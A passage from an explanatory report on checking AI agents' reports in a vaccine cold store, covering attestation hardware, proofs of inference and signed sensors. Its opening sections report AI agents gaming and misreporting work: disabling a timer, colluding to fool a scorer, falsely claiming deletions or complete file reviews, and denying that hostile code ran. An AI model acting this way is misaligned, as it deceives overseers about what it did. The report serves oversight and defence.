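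Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a test for part of this problem in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Measurement tampering means producing good readings without the good outcome. The test used four sets of text examples, one of them about a diamond in a vault. Each example came with several readings meant to show whether the desired outcome occurred. In some examples every reading was positive because the outcome was real, and in others because of tampering. Detection methods had to tell these cases apart, with correct answers available only for easier, trusted examples. The researchers' methods beat simple baselines on most of the sets but fell short of the best possible performance.

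Since then, models have tampered with the checks on their own work outside purpose-built examples. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3, when asked to write faster code, disabled a synchronisation step that a timer relied on. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's automatic scorer. These agents tampered with software, but an agent that runs equipment has a similar opportunity wherever it can influence what a sensor is exposed to.

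### How often agents misreport

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts and controlled their own virtual machines. One researcher pressed an agent called Ash to delete a message containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its local email setup and claimed the secret was gone. Ash's owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

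In several cases, agents reported that tasks were complete when the state of the system contradicted their reports. The study gives no rate because the researchers aimed to show that such failures exist and chose requests to provoke them.

Smyth and colleagues measured how often agents leave a file review incomplete without saying so. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a payments program before its release, and recorded which files each agent opened. All the files fit within what the model could process at once, and the researchers had not broken any tools. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or failed to disclose the gap.

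The 80.4% applies only to incomplete reviews. Of all 1,140 runs, 622 (55%) produced misleading reports. This count was lenient, because a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single distinctive line from it. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

The result also depends on whether omissions count as misleading. In 8 of its 100 runs, Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review it had not done, the lowest share of any model. In another 54, it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. With omissions included, it misled more often than seven of the other eleven models.

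*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a new method for training AI. Both models repeated near-identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Claude Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye describe the write-ups as not directly untrue, and the problems were mostly omissions. Two models on one research task are too few to show how often this happens in general, but the cold store's agent could similarly read a logger five times and report the coolest result.

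Logs kept outside the agent's control can expose omissions and false denials. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) covers tests in which hostile code ran because its file had the same name as a module the program needed.

In that 2026 study, the code was triggered in 62 trials, but the agents' final reports mentioned the problem in only 13. Three of those 13 reports denied that the code had run, although independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. One agent had also deleted the file that marked an execution, so checking only the final state would have missed it. The trials show how agents report an attack, not how often they misreport ordinary work.

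The health service can't read published cheating rates as rates of false reports, because an agent can cheat and admit it, or work properly and still misreport the result. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Faisal reports that the December 2026 results range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

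The newer models in that comparison often cheat less. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1% (uncertainty range 1.2% to 7.8%). The file-review study tested models older than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2, so its rates may also be too high for current models.

All five models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). These counts don't show how often each model cheated.

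Any such count also depends on how clearly the instructions state the rules. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that a chess game would test "your ability". The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final output. When Hoang added a definition that limited "your own ability" to the model's own reasoning, it did not use the program in any of five attempts. The health service should define "arrived at 5 °C" and "accepted" before it counts false reports. It should also count inventions, contradictions and omissions separately.

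| Kind of falsehood | How it could affect delivery 17 | Check that can catch it | Check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The probe cools to 5 °C before the vaccine does | The full journey record; a second, calibrated thermometer | A signature on the reading, which is genuine but unrepresentative |
| Invention by the model | The logger file never arrives, and the model writes 5 °C anyway | Matching each claim to a log that the agent cannot edit | Remote attestation, because approved software can also invent |
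| Altered or replayed data | Someone sends the file from delivery 12 again | Signed readings with a counter; a sensor on a separate path | Matching the report to a log that already holds the false data |
| Arranged scene | The driver carries the logger in a cool bag | A physical cross-check, such as a thermometer placed among the vials on arrival | Signed readings, because the logger is working correctly |

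## Proving which software produced a report

An investigator who checks a report against the agent's log relies on the software that wrote the log. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that this software may itself be under suspicion. If someone swaps the model or disables a safety filter, the system can keep producing well-formed, correctly signed records. The health service approved one version of its agent in March. To know that this version wrote the report on delivery 17 in June, the service needs evidence from something the agent's software cannot alter.

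### How remote attestation works

Some processors can supply that evidence through remote attestation. On the server that runs the cold store's agent, it would work as follows:

1. The chip maker puts a secret signing key in the chip, or the chip generates one that never leaves it. The maker signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the server starts, code in read-only memory hashes the next program, the bootloader, before running it. The bootloader hashes the operating system, which in turn hashes the agent's program.
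3. The agent runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the processor. Other software on the server, including the administrator's, cannot read or change the agent's code and data there.
4. Whoever wants to check the server sends it a fresh random number, called a nonce.
5. The chip signs a statement containing the nonce and the hashes.
6. The checker verifies the signature and follows the chain of certificates back to the chip maker. It then confirms that the nonce is the one it sent and compares the hashes with an approved list.

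Each program is hashed before it runs, so a modified program has no chance to hide its own hash. Some chips combine the whole sequence in one register R, using the rule

new R = H(old R ‖ H(next program))

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value. If anyone changes one program, or the order in which the programs load, the final value will differ from the approved one.

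*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) concludes that a server that passes these checks "was launched with the approved software state". The hashes describe the software only at launch, so they stay the same if an intruder later exploits a flaw in the approved program.

### Who checks the statement

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an architecture document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, calls the machine that produces the evidence the *attester*, the party that checks it the *verifier*, and the party that acts on the result the *relying party*. For delivery 17, the attester is the agent's server and the relying parties are the clinics. The health service's security staff could run the verifier, using approved hashes from the team that tested the agent. The clinics would then only have to check the verifier's signature and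 would not need to know about chip certificates.

The server can obtain a signed result from the verifier and attach it to its reports. Alternatively, each clinic can forward the server's evidence to the verifier and wait for an answer. Attaching a stored result works even when the verifier is offline, but the server's software may have changed since the verifier issued the result.

Equipment can be a relying party too. Birkholz and colleagues describe power grids and chemical plants that accept commands only from software that has passed attestation. The cold store's controller could likewise refuse new setpoints from an unapproved agent and return to its fixed setpoint of 5 °C.

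The checker also has to know that the evidence is recent. A signed timestamp requires a trustworthy clock, and Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have to use a clock outside the protected area. The checker can instead send a nonce, a new number that the chip includes in its signed statement. This shows that the chip signed the statement after the checker sent the number, although some of the values in the statement may be older. If there are many devices, a central server can send them all a new identifier at regular intervals, and each device includes the latest one in its evidence.

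Verifier software can get this check wrong. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports such a gap in Veraison, an open-source verifier. The health service can test its own verifier by sending it an old statement and confirming that the verifier rejects it.

### Hardware from controllers to servers

Types of trusted hardware differ in how much of an agent they can protect. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys six kinds of TEE. The list below includes four of them, along with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), an older and simpler device. A virtual machine is a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others.

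| Hardware | What it protects | Where it is found | Main limit for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Signing keys and a record of start-up hashes | Most business PCs and servers, some industrial computers | It does not isolate the running agent, and other software has to supply the hashes |
| Arm TrustZone | Keys and small programs in a separate "secure world" | Phones, vehicles and small embedded devices | It has little memory and cannot protect a separate graphics processor (GPU) |
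| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Intel servers | Programs inside the virtual machine have little protection from one another |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | AMD servers | Virtual machines cannot share protected memory |
| Nvidia H100 confidential mode | The model and its data in GPU memory | Data centres | It needs TDX or SEV-SNP to protect the processor side |

The cold store would probably need several of these. The agent's program could run in a protected virtual machine, and its large language model, which runs on GPUs, could use the H100's confidential mode. Forough and colleagues cite benchmarks in which such GPUs lost 4 to 8% of their throughput. The cooling controller and the temperature loggers are small devices, for which TrustZone or a TPM is more realistic.

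If the health service instead buys access to a model on a supplier's servers, its own hardware can attest only the program that sends the requests. The supplier would have to attest the machines that run the model.

### Signing the acceptance report

A program's hash usually leaves out the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) because they are in a separate file. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that hashes the weights once at start-up. Each signed output then identifies the model, the inputs and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions).

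The health service could sign its acceptance reports in a similar way. When the agent finishes the report on delivery 17, the program in the TEE would calculate

d = H(nonce ‖ counter ‖ time ‖ model hash ‖ instructions hash ‖ input hash ‖ output hash)

and give d to the chip, which signs it together with the start-up hashes. The report includes each field in readable form, so the verifier can recalculate d and detect any change.

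| Signed field | Fraud it rules out | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | Passing off an old statement as new | The verifier uses each number once |
| Counter | Hiding a report: if numbers 41 and 43 arrive, 42 is missing | Nobody can reset the counter |
| Time | Backdating the acceptance | The clock is trustworthy |
| Software hash | Starting an altered version of the agent's program | The approved list is correct |
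| Model hash | Substituting an untested or cheaper model | The approved program hashes the weights it loads |
| Instructions hash | Deleting the rule that requires a full journey record | The hash covers all standing instructions |
| Input hash | Editing the logger file after the decision | Someone keeps the original file |
| Output hash | Changing "rejected" to "accepted" | The clinic checks the text it received |

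Sokolov tested a smaller version of this scheme, in which a TPM signed a nonce together with a hash of the action's outcome. The verifier accepted a correct statement and caught three frauds, each with a different check. A changed model hash did not match the approved value, a replayed statement had the wrong nonce, and a forged outcome did not match the signed hash. Sokolov simulated the TPM in software and used a stand-in for the model's hash, so the experiment shows that the checks work together but not how well real hardware would resist an attacker.

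The operator also must not have access to the key. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a record with many of the same fields, which the deployer signs with its own key. Its checks detect altered outputs and reused nonces, but a deployer that holds the key could sign the output of a different model.

The input hash can also reveal reused data. If someone resubmits the logger file from delivery 12 for delivery 17, both reports will carry the same input hash. Changing a single character of the file would change the hash and hide the reuse, so the readings also need protection on their way from the sensor.

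### Omega: attesting the model, code and policy together

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that attests most of what determines an agent's behaviour. Omega runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine on an AMD server, with the language model on an Nvidia H100. A separate program checks every tool call against a written policy, which can restrict which tools an agent uses and the values it passes to them, limit the number of calls, or require the user's approval.

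When a user first attests the platform, the AMD chip signs a statement containing the user's nonce, a hash of the GPU's own attestation and a hash of a public key for an encrypted connection. For each later request, Omega signs the hashes of the input, the user's policy and the result. It combines them with stored hashes of the model, its data and the agent's policy, which avoids hashing a large model again for every answer.

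For the cold store, the policy could forbid setpoints below 3 °C and require a person to approve each batch before the agent releases it. A clinic could then confirm that those rules were in force when the agent accepted delivery 17. The policy checker is still software on the same server, so it cannot replace a separate thermostat.

Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, and Omega can reuse many of these results. Attesting an input and output added about 0.2 seconds, which would hardly matter for a delivery that takes several minutes to unload. Each step of an agent's task took 7% longer on average than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, which separate programs less strictly. Neither percentage includes the time spent calculating hashes.

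Bodea and colleagues also used an automated prover to check the attestation protocol. They showed that if the hardware's own attestation works and a user accepts the final statement, a genuine Omega system produced the result. However, the prototype they timed lacked Omega's trusted start-up and its isolation between components. They estimated from a small test that the isolation would add at most 0.03% to the running time.

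### Proof-of-Guardrail: attesting only the safety check

A developer may want to keep an agent private. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) attest only the guardrail, a public program that checks the agent's answers for problems such as unsafe content. The TEE hashes a wrapper program containing the guardrail, then loads the private agent without hashing it. For each answer, the TEE signs the wrapper's hash together with a hash of the question and answer.

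The researchers altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the answer in another 100, and the checks detected every change. Running in the TEE increased response time by 34% on average. Producing a statement took about 0.1 seconds and checking one took about 5 milliseconds.

The server cost 18.5 times as much, mainly because the TEE needed a machine with more memory. The price rose from $0.0104 to $0.192 an hour, or from about $91 to $1,700 a year. A regional vaccine store could probably afford the difference.

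Jin and colleagues warn readers not to treat or advertise the result as proof of safety. In their tests, the guardrail for unsafe content caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and an attestation would also have been valid for the 46% it missed. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent that gets past it. If the wrapper has a flaw, the unhashed agent might bypass the guardrail entirely.

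The model was also outside the attested code. The wrapper sent requests to GPT-5.1 through an outside service, so users could verify which service the wrapper called but had to trust that service to run the right model. When a supplier advertises an "attested agent", a health service should therefore ask which components were hashed.

### How far the evidence extends beyond single answers

Forough and colleagues find that TEEs can prevent a cloud company's administrators from reading or altering an agent's protected data, which software defences alone cannot do. But most of the evidence comes from systems that protect a single model call. Much less of it concerns long-term memory, tool use and cooperation between agents, and no established framework covers an agent from end to end.

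Someone who controls the server could restore an old copy of the cold-store agent's saved data. The approved software would then run with last week's stock record and might order vaccine that has already arrived. Omega protects against this by numbering each entry in its stored memory with a counter that only goes up.

The store's agent might rely on the supplier's agent, which relies on the carrier's. Each could attest the next, but Forough and colleagues say nobody has yet worked out a complete method for deciding when the clinic can trust the whole chain.

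The survey also cites a 2025 poll of more than 600 IT leaders in which 75% said their organisations were adopting this technology. Only 18% had it in production, and the rest were piloting or testing it.

A TEE cannot guarantee that the agent stays available, because a cloud company can still stop the machine and the attestation service can fail. If the verifier is down when a van arrives, staff should put the boxes in refrigerated quarantine until they can check the agent's report.

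### What a valid attestation leaves open

A valid attestation is good evidence that the server started the approved software and that this software linked a particular output to particular inputs. But the program calculates the input and output hashes itself, and the chip signs whatever value it receives. If a bug makes the program hash the wrong file, the attestation will still pass every check.

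The inputs may also be false, as when the driver carried the logger in a cool bag. Attestation confirms only which file the agent used.

The approved model can also invent a reading. Attestation doesn't prevent this, but it helps an investigator detect it afterwards. If the health service kept the inputs, the investigator can use the signed hash to confirm that they are what the model received, then check whether they include a temperature.

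Finally, the approved software may be unsafe. Forough and colleagues note that a model corrupted during training will still pass attestation, because it is hashed after training. An approved model may also obey an instruction hidden in a delivery note, such as "this carrier does not need a logger file", and its hash will still match.

An approved hash is therefore only as useful as the tests behind it. If the agent wrongly accepted 1 in 500 test deliveries in March, a matching hash in June lets the health service apply that error rate to the software now running, as long as the deliveries are similar. The match does not show whether the agent has wrongly accepted today's delivery. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so proving an agent's identity cannot guarantee how it will act.

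Every update changes the hashes. If staff approve each new version without testing it, just to keep the system working, the attestations will stay valid but the March results will no longer apply.

### Running the model again

A checker can avoid relying on the chip maker by running the model again on the same input and comparing the answers. This takes about as much computation as the original run. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that the checker needs the model's weights, the full input and the random seed used to choose the words. Customers of closed models have only their own part of the input.

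Even with all three, two runs may differ without any fraud. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that the order can depend on the software and on how many requests the server handles at once. If this changes one word, every later word can change too. The health service would need to keep the software and settings the same, or accept small differences and risk missing a small fraud.

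### Proving the computation mathematically

A server can also attach a mathematical proof that a particular model produced an output from a given input. The verifier can check this proof without the weights or trusted hardware. A zero-knowledge proof keeps the weights secret.

These proofs rely on random checks that cost much less than repeating the work. Suppose a server claims that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C. The verifier picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether

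A(B·r) = C·r

For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number p, a wrong product C passes with a probability of at most 1/p, or about one in two billion when p is near 2³¹. Proof systems for language models use related checks on every step of the model, with a published commitment in place of the weights.

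Cryptographic proofs of a model's computation are becoming much faster. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). That paper proposes a lighter method whose proofs take about 12 milliseconds to check, but its security depends on an assumed property of models instead of on cryptography.

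Solberg's system, Sable, proved a run of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) through a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost about 6.4 cents. The cold store would pay about $1.30 a day for 20 deliveries. Cost is therefore no longer a serious obstacle for acceptance reports, but a minute and a half would be too long for a fast control loop.

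Sable is also not zero-knowledge, so it suits models whose weights are already public. Its proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. On one text test, this version's preferred next token matched the original's at 86% of positions. The health service would therefore have to run and test the whole-number version instead of relying on tests of the original.

Solberg describes another system, Anthropic's FlashProve, which keeps the weights secret and can handle a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, each proof covers only one output token. Song says proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the input.

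Song's own design leaves the ordinary model in place and proves random samples of its work. At the default settings, a supplier could replace just under half of the output tokens and still pass. Sampling may be enough to catch a supplier that saves money by using a cheaper model throughout. But a fraudster needs to change only one word, such as "rejected" to "accepted", and Song states that the design does not protect against such small changes.

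| Method | What the checker has to trust | Cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | The chip maker, the verifier and the approved program | About 0.2 seconds per report in Omega, plus slower running | A flaw in the hardware or the approved program |
| Running the model again | Its own copy of the model and software | About one extra run | It needs the weights, full input and random seed |
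| Mathematical proof | The cryptography and the published commitment to the weights | 41 to 50 times the original run in Sable | It covers a whole-number version of the model |

All three methods assume the logger file is accurate. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing zero-knowledge systems prove only the model's computation, so a dishonest provider could still invent the results of the tools an agent uses. In the cold store, the temperature logger is one of those tools, so a valid proof could still be based on a false reading.

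## Signing readings at the sensor

Even if the cold store's agent runs in a flawless TEE, the TEE protects a temperature reading only after it has passed from the probe through the cable, the driver and ordinary memory. An intruder who controls the driver can change the reading from 11.1 to 5.0, and the TEE will sign a report based on the 5.0.

*IoT Notary* (Panwar, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes a working system with this gap. At the University of California, Irvine, a protected program on an Intel processor seals the records of which devices joined the campus Wi-Fi, so that users can detect later changes. Sealing takes 21% more storage. But the design assumes that nobody can tamper with the sensors or imitate them, and those are most of the ways to cheat on a lorry carrying vaccine.

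Attackers can target the connection to the sensor. Noori and Shepherd cite an attack that changed the operating modes and sampling rates of a drone's sensors by injecting commands on their bus. They also cite a flaw in Qualcomm's TEE that let one protected program read data from a sensor connection that another had opened. A TEE therefore has to block access to the connection by anything other than the program that opened it, including other protected programs.

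### Where protection can begin

Designers can narrow the gap by starting the protection closer to the physical quantity being measured. Each step closer removes something the operator has to trust, but usually requires new hardware.

| Where protection begins | What the operator still has to trust | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Signing software on the main computer | The software that separates the signing program from everything else, the driver, the cable and the sensor | No new sensor hardware, but a TPM or similar chip in the computer |
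| A TEE that owns the sensor's connection | The TEE and its driver, the settings that keep other software out, the cable and the sensor | A processor with a TEE, and a little time to sign each reading |
| A controller beside the sensor | The controller, its key, and the short wire to the sensor | Extra circuitry and power |
| A key inside the sensor | The sensor and its maker | A dearer sensor, and a new key with every replacement |

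Stefan Saroiu and Alec Wolman described both ends of this range in *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message* (2010). They designed for phones, whose owners could fake a location or alter a photograph. One design needs no hardware beyond a TPM but, according to a patent application of theirs, relies on a virtualised environment. The other builds the signing hardware into the sensor, which is more secure but requires changing the sensor.

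Cost has held back signing inside the sensor, because even the cheapest TPM costs about ten times as much as the small processor in a typical sensor device. Haider and Rinner (2018), in *Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things*, avoid the TPM by deriving the key from the sensor's own chip. Tiny manufacturing differences make each chip respond differently to the same electrical input, and a circuit called a physically unclonable function (PUF) turns that response into a key. Their prototype paired an image sensor with a separate programmable chip, so it demonstrated the method but was not a finished sensor.

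### Signing the settings with the reading

In *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (2012), Liu, Saroiu and colleagues built working software for signing GPS readings. They acknowledged that signing inside the sensor would be more secure, but chose software because sensor makers work on thin margins and extra logic might raise the price.

Liu and colleagues also showed that signing only the reading can be unsafe. Some GPS devices have a simulation mode, in which a genuine receiver would sign a location where it has never been. They put the reading and the settings that affect it under a single signature. For a temperature logger, those settings would include the unit, the interval between readings, any averaging and the calibration offset. If the signature covered only the reading, someone could set an offset of −6 °C and get a signed 5 °C from a box at 11 °C.

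Ordinary processing also breaks signatures. Liu and colleagues give the example of cropping a photo before uploading it. In the cold store, an hourly average computed from twelve signed readings has no signature of its own. The health service can keep the signed originals, or run the averaging program in a TEE and attest it.

The team built the design twice. On a PC, they changed a hypervisor so that it moved the GPS receiver's serial port from the main operating system to a protected virtual machine. The port then appeared empty to the main system. On an Arm board, they used TrustZone, but the board could not reserve the port for the secure world, so the secure program had to keep exclusive use of the processor until it had a complete reading.

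Signing took 46 milliseconds on the Arm board with slow software, and a better implementation was more than four times as fast. Either delay is negligible for a logger that records every five minutes.

### Proving that the sensor's code ran

TrustZone and TPMs are too large or expensive for the cheapest sensor devices, which have a few kilobytes of memory. Simple remote attestation works on these devices, but it verifies only that the right program is in memory. Malware could leave the program that reads the temperature untouched, never run it, and send an invented number.

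De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, designed a small hardware addition to close that gap. They later renamed it APEX. A request for a reading works as follows:

1. The verifier sends a fresh random number and specifies the code to run.
2. When the processor reaches the first instruction of that code, the hardware sets a one-bit flag, EXEC, to 1. No software can write this bit.
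3. The hardware sets the flag back to 0 if anything interrupts the code. It does the same if anything changes the code, its output or the random number before the proof is finished.
4. A program in read-only memory calculates the proof and sends it with the output.

The proof is a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that someone can compute or check only with a shared secret key:

proof = MAC(k, code ‖ output ‖ settings ‖ EXEC)

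Here k comes from the device's secret key and the random number, and the settings include that number and the memory areas involved. The verifier computes the same formula with the approved code and EXEC = 1. If the two tags match, then after the request the approved code ran from its first instruction to its last and produced that output.

The random number has to stay fixed from the start of the run. Otherwise malware could run the code at noon, when the room was cold, wait for a request at three o'clock, and attach the new number to the old reading.

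De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built a fire sensor this way and used a computer to check the hardware design, called APEX, against its specification. APEX needed about 12% more logic than attestation alone. A proof took at most about 900 milliseconds on a chip running at 8 MHz.

The researchers describe sensors built this way as ones that "cannot lie", but the proof only rules out readings faked by other software. It covers the code that read the input pin, so the device would still produce a valid proof if someone soldered a resistor in place of the probe. The approved code may also have a bug. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) points out that APEX does not by default protect against attacks that hijack a running program without changing its instructions.

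To detect such attacks, a device can log the path the program took. *TRACES* (Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues, 2024) does this on an ordinary Arm microcontroller with TrustZone. Because a hijacked device could withhold the log, the secure world takes over at set times and resends it until the verifier replies. The application is paused until that reply arrives. A shipment logger could tolerate the pause, but if the same chip controlled the compressor, a network failure could stop the cooling.

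APEX and TRACES reveal a problem after it happens. *Privacy-from-Birth* (De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) presents VERSA, which prevents unapproved software from reading the sensor. Its hardware blocks the sensor pins until a remote controller sends a token that allows one run of one program. Any attempt to interrupt that run resets the device and erases the data.

VERSA is designed to protect privacy, for example by stopping malware from listening through a microphone. Its strict control of access would also help a temperature logger, but the logger would need a token for each reading, or 576 tokens for a two-day journey with a reading every five minutes. The controller can issue tokens in batches, so the health service could load them before departure.

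### Accounting for every output

The health service may also want to know why a compressor started or a valve closed. *Authentic execution of distributed event-driven applications with a small TCB* (Noorman, Mühlberg and Piessens, 2017) addresses this. It aims to guarantee that a program produces only outputs that its source code allows.

An extended version, *End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* (2022), connects outputs to physical inputs. Each part of the program runs in a TEE and accepts only authenticated messages. Only one module can operate each output device, and the input devices have similar protection. An investigator who sees an output can therefore trace it through known code to real events at the sensors. In the paper's irrigation example, if the system turns off the water supply, physical inputs must have shown that the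 field had flooded.

The guarantee is that any output can be traced back to the inputs that produced it. A warm room may still fail to start the compressor, because an attacker can block a message. Tracing also explains less about a language-model agent than about an ordinary controller, whose rule anyone can read. If the agent writes a setpoint of −2 °C, the investigator can establish which readings and model produced the command, but cannot learn from the source code why the agent chose that value.

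Guarantees of this kind depend on many small steps of reasoning, in which people make mistakes. *Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) uses a proof checker to verify such guarantees for programs that mix trusted, attested and hostile code. One of its three examples models a trusted sensor on a simplified processor, so the proof does not cover any device on sale.

### SensorGuard-RV: from the sensor to the processor

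These designs all keep some software on the path between the sensor and the program that uses the reading. Noori and Shepherd's SensorGuard-RV, from November 2026, replaces most of that software with fixed hardware. Their prototype is a programmable chip with an open-source processor, connected to an accelerometer.

When the device starts, trusted firmware sets the sensor's range and sampling rate. It then hands the sensor over to a dedicated controller, and nothing can reverse this until the next restart. The handover also disconnects the ordinary receive line, so software that tries to read the sensor directly gets only zeros. Software can still request a reading but can no longer change the sensor's settings.

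For each request, the controller reads the sensor, packs the result into 4 bytes and encrypts it. The encryption produces a 16-byte tag that exposes any change. The controller adds a 4-byte counter, which makes a 24-byte packet. The tag also depends on a 12-byte random number that the hardware draws after each restart and never reveals.

Ordinary software then copies the packet through ordinary memory. It can delay or lose the packet, but it cannot read the value or alter it without detection. A special processor instruction recalculates the tag and compares the counter with that of the last packet it accepted. It releases the decrypted value to the program only if the tag matches and the counter is higher. It rejects an old packet because the counter is too low, and a packet from before a restart because the random number has changed.

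A program can still misuse the result. The instruction returns zero when the tag check fails. Zero is also a possible reading, so the program has to look at a separate status value. In a cold store, a program that skipped this step could mistake a rejected packet for a reading of 0 °C and stop the cooling.

The counter shows the order of the readings but not their age. Malware could hold back the newest packet for an hour while the room warmed, then deliver it as the latest reading. Noori and Shepherd leave a time limit for future work. Until then, the cold store's controller could treat a late reading as a sensor failure, but it would have to time each request itself with a clock that the attacker can't change.

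Also, only the chip that made the packet can verify it, because the same secret key creates and checks the tag. A clinic would need that key to verify the packet, and anyone with the key could forge readings. For clinics to be able to trust a reading, attested software on the device would have to sign the released value with a private key. SensorGuard-RV does not attest that software, so it has to be combined with software attestation.

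### Speed, power and batteries

A protected reading takes 51.9 microseconds. Reading the sensor over its wire takes 49 of those, and encrypting and decrypting take 0.3. The prototype completed 10,000 readings in a row without an error, at 19,015 a second. This was 5.3% faster than the same processor reading the sensor through ordinary software, probably because the processor doesn't have to handle each byte when there is a dedicated controller.

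The rate is for the protected path; the sensor produced only 100 new values a second. At full speed, the counter would run out after about 2.6 days, and the processor would then reject every packet until a restart. At one reading a second, the counter would last 136 years.

Power consumption is the more serious drawback. The design software estimated that the whole chip's consumption would rise from 118 to 368 milliwatts, but nobody measured it on the board. For a cooling controller on mains electricity, the extra 0.25 watts comes to about 2.2 kilowatt-hours a year, which is negligible compared with what a compressor uses.

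A shipment logger has much less energy available. A 9 watt-hour battery would last 76 hours at 118 milliwatts but only 24 hours at 368 milliwatts, which is too short for a two-day journey. A practical logger would sleep between readings. If it woke every five minutes and ran at full power for a tenth of a second, the protected chip would use about 0.003 watt-hours a day, plus whatever it drew while asleep.

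If the logger sleeps by switching the chip off, the chip restarts each time the logger wakes. The firmware must then configure the sensor and hand it over to the chip again, and the chip rejects any packet from before the restart. The logger would therefore have to check each reading before going back to sleep and protect the stored file by other means. A purpose-built chip would probably use less power than the prototype's programmable one.

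Like Liu and colleagues, Noori and Shepherd do not defend against manipulation of the physical quantity being measured. Liu and colleagues give the example of a lighter held beside a temperature sensor. Noori and Shepherd also trust the sensor, its wire on the circuit board and the start-up firmware, and they do not defend against someone who tampers with the board or extracts the key. These exclusions matter more for shipments than for a locked plant room, because a carrier has custody of the logger for the whole journey.

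### A genuine key on a false picture

A signing device can also fail even if no one steals its key. In August 2025 Nikon introduced a service that lets its Z6III camera sign pictures, mainly for news organisations and others who need trustworthy images. The signatures follow C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a picture came from.

Adam Horshack, who owned one of the cameras, found a flaw within about a week. The camera's multiple-exposure mode combines several pictures into one. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), this mode accepted a file from a camera without the signing feature, and the signing camera then signed the result. Horshack then converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane into Nikon's file format and got the camera to sign that too.

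The signature was genuine and nobody had altered the picture after the camera signed it, but the camera's software had let the key sign an image that had not come through the lens. A temperature logger could have the same weakness if it can import a file, merge two journeys or run a demonstration, and then signs whatever is in its memory. Before buying loggers, the health service can feed a made-up file to each of these functions and check whether the logger signs it.

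Nikon suspended the service on 5 September and later confirmed that it would revoke every certificate issued so far, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the suspension only stopped owners from installing new certificates, so cameras that already had one could go on signing. Revocation works only when whoever checks a picture also checks whether its certificate has been revoked, and heise online's *Photo news* reported that some websites for checking pictures still accepted the false ones.

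### Looking after keys and calibration

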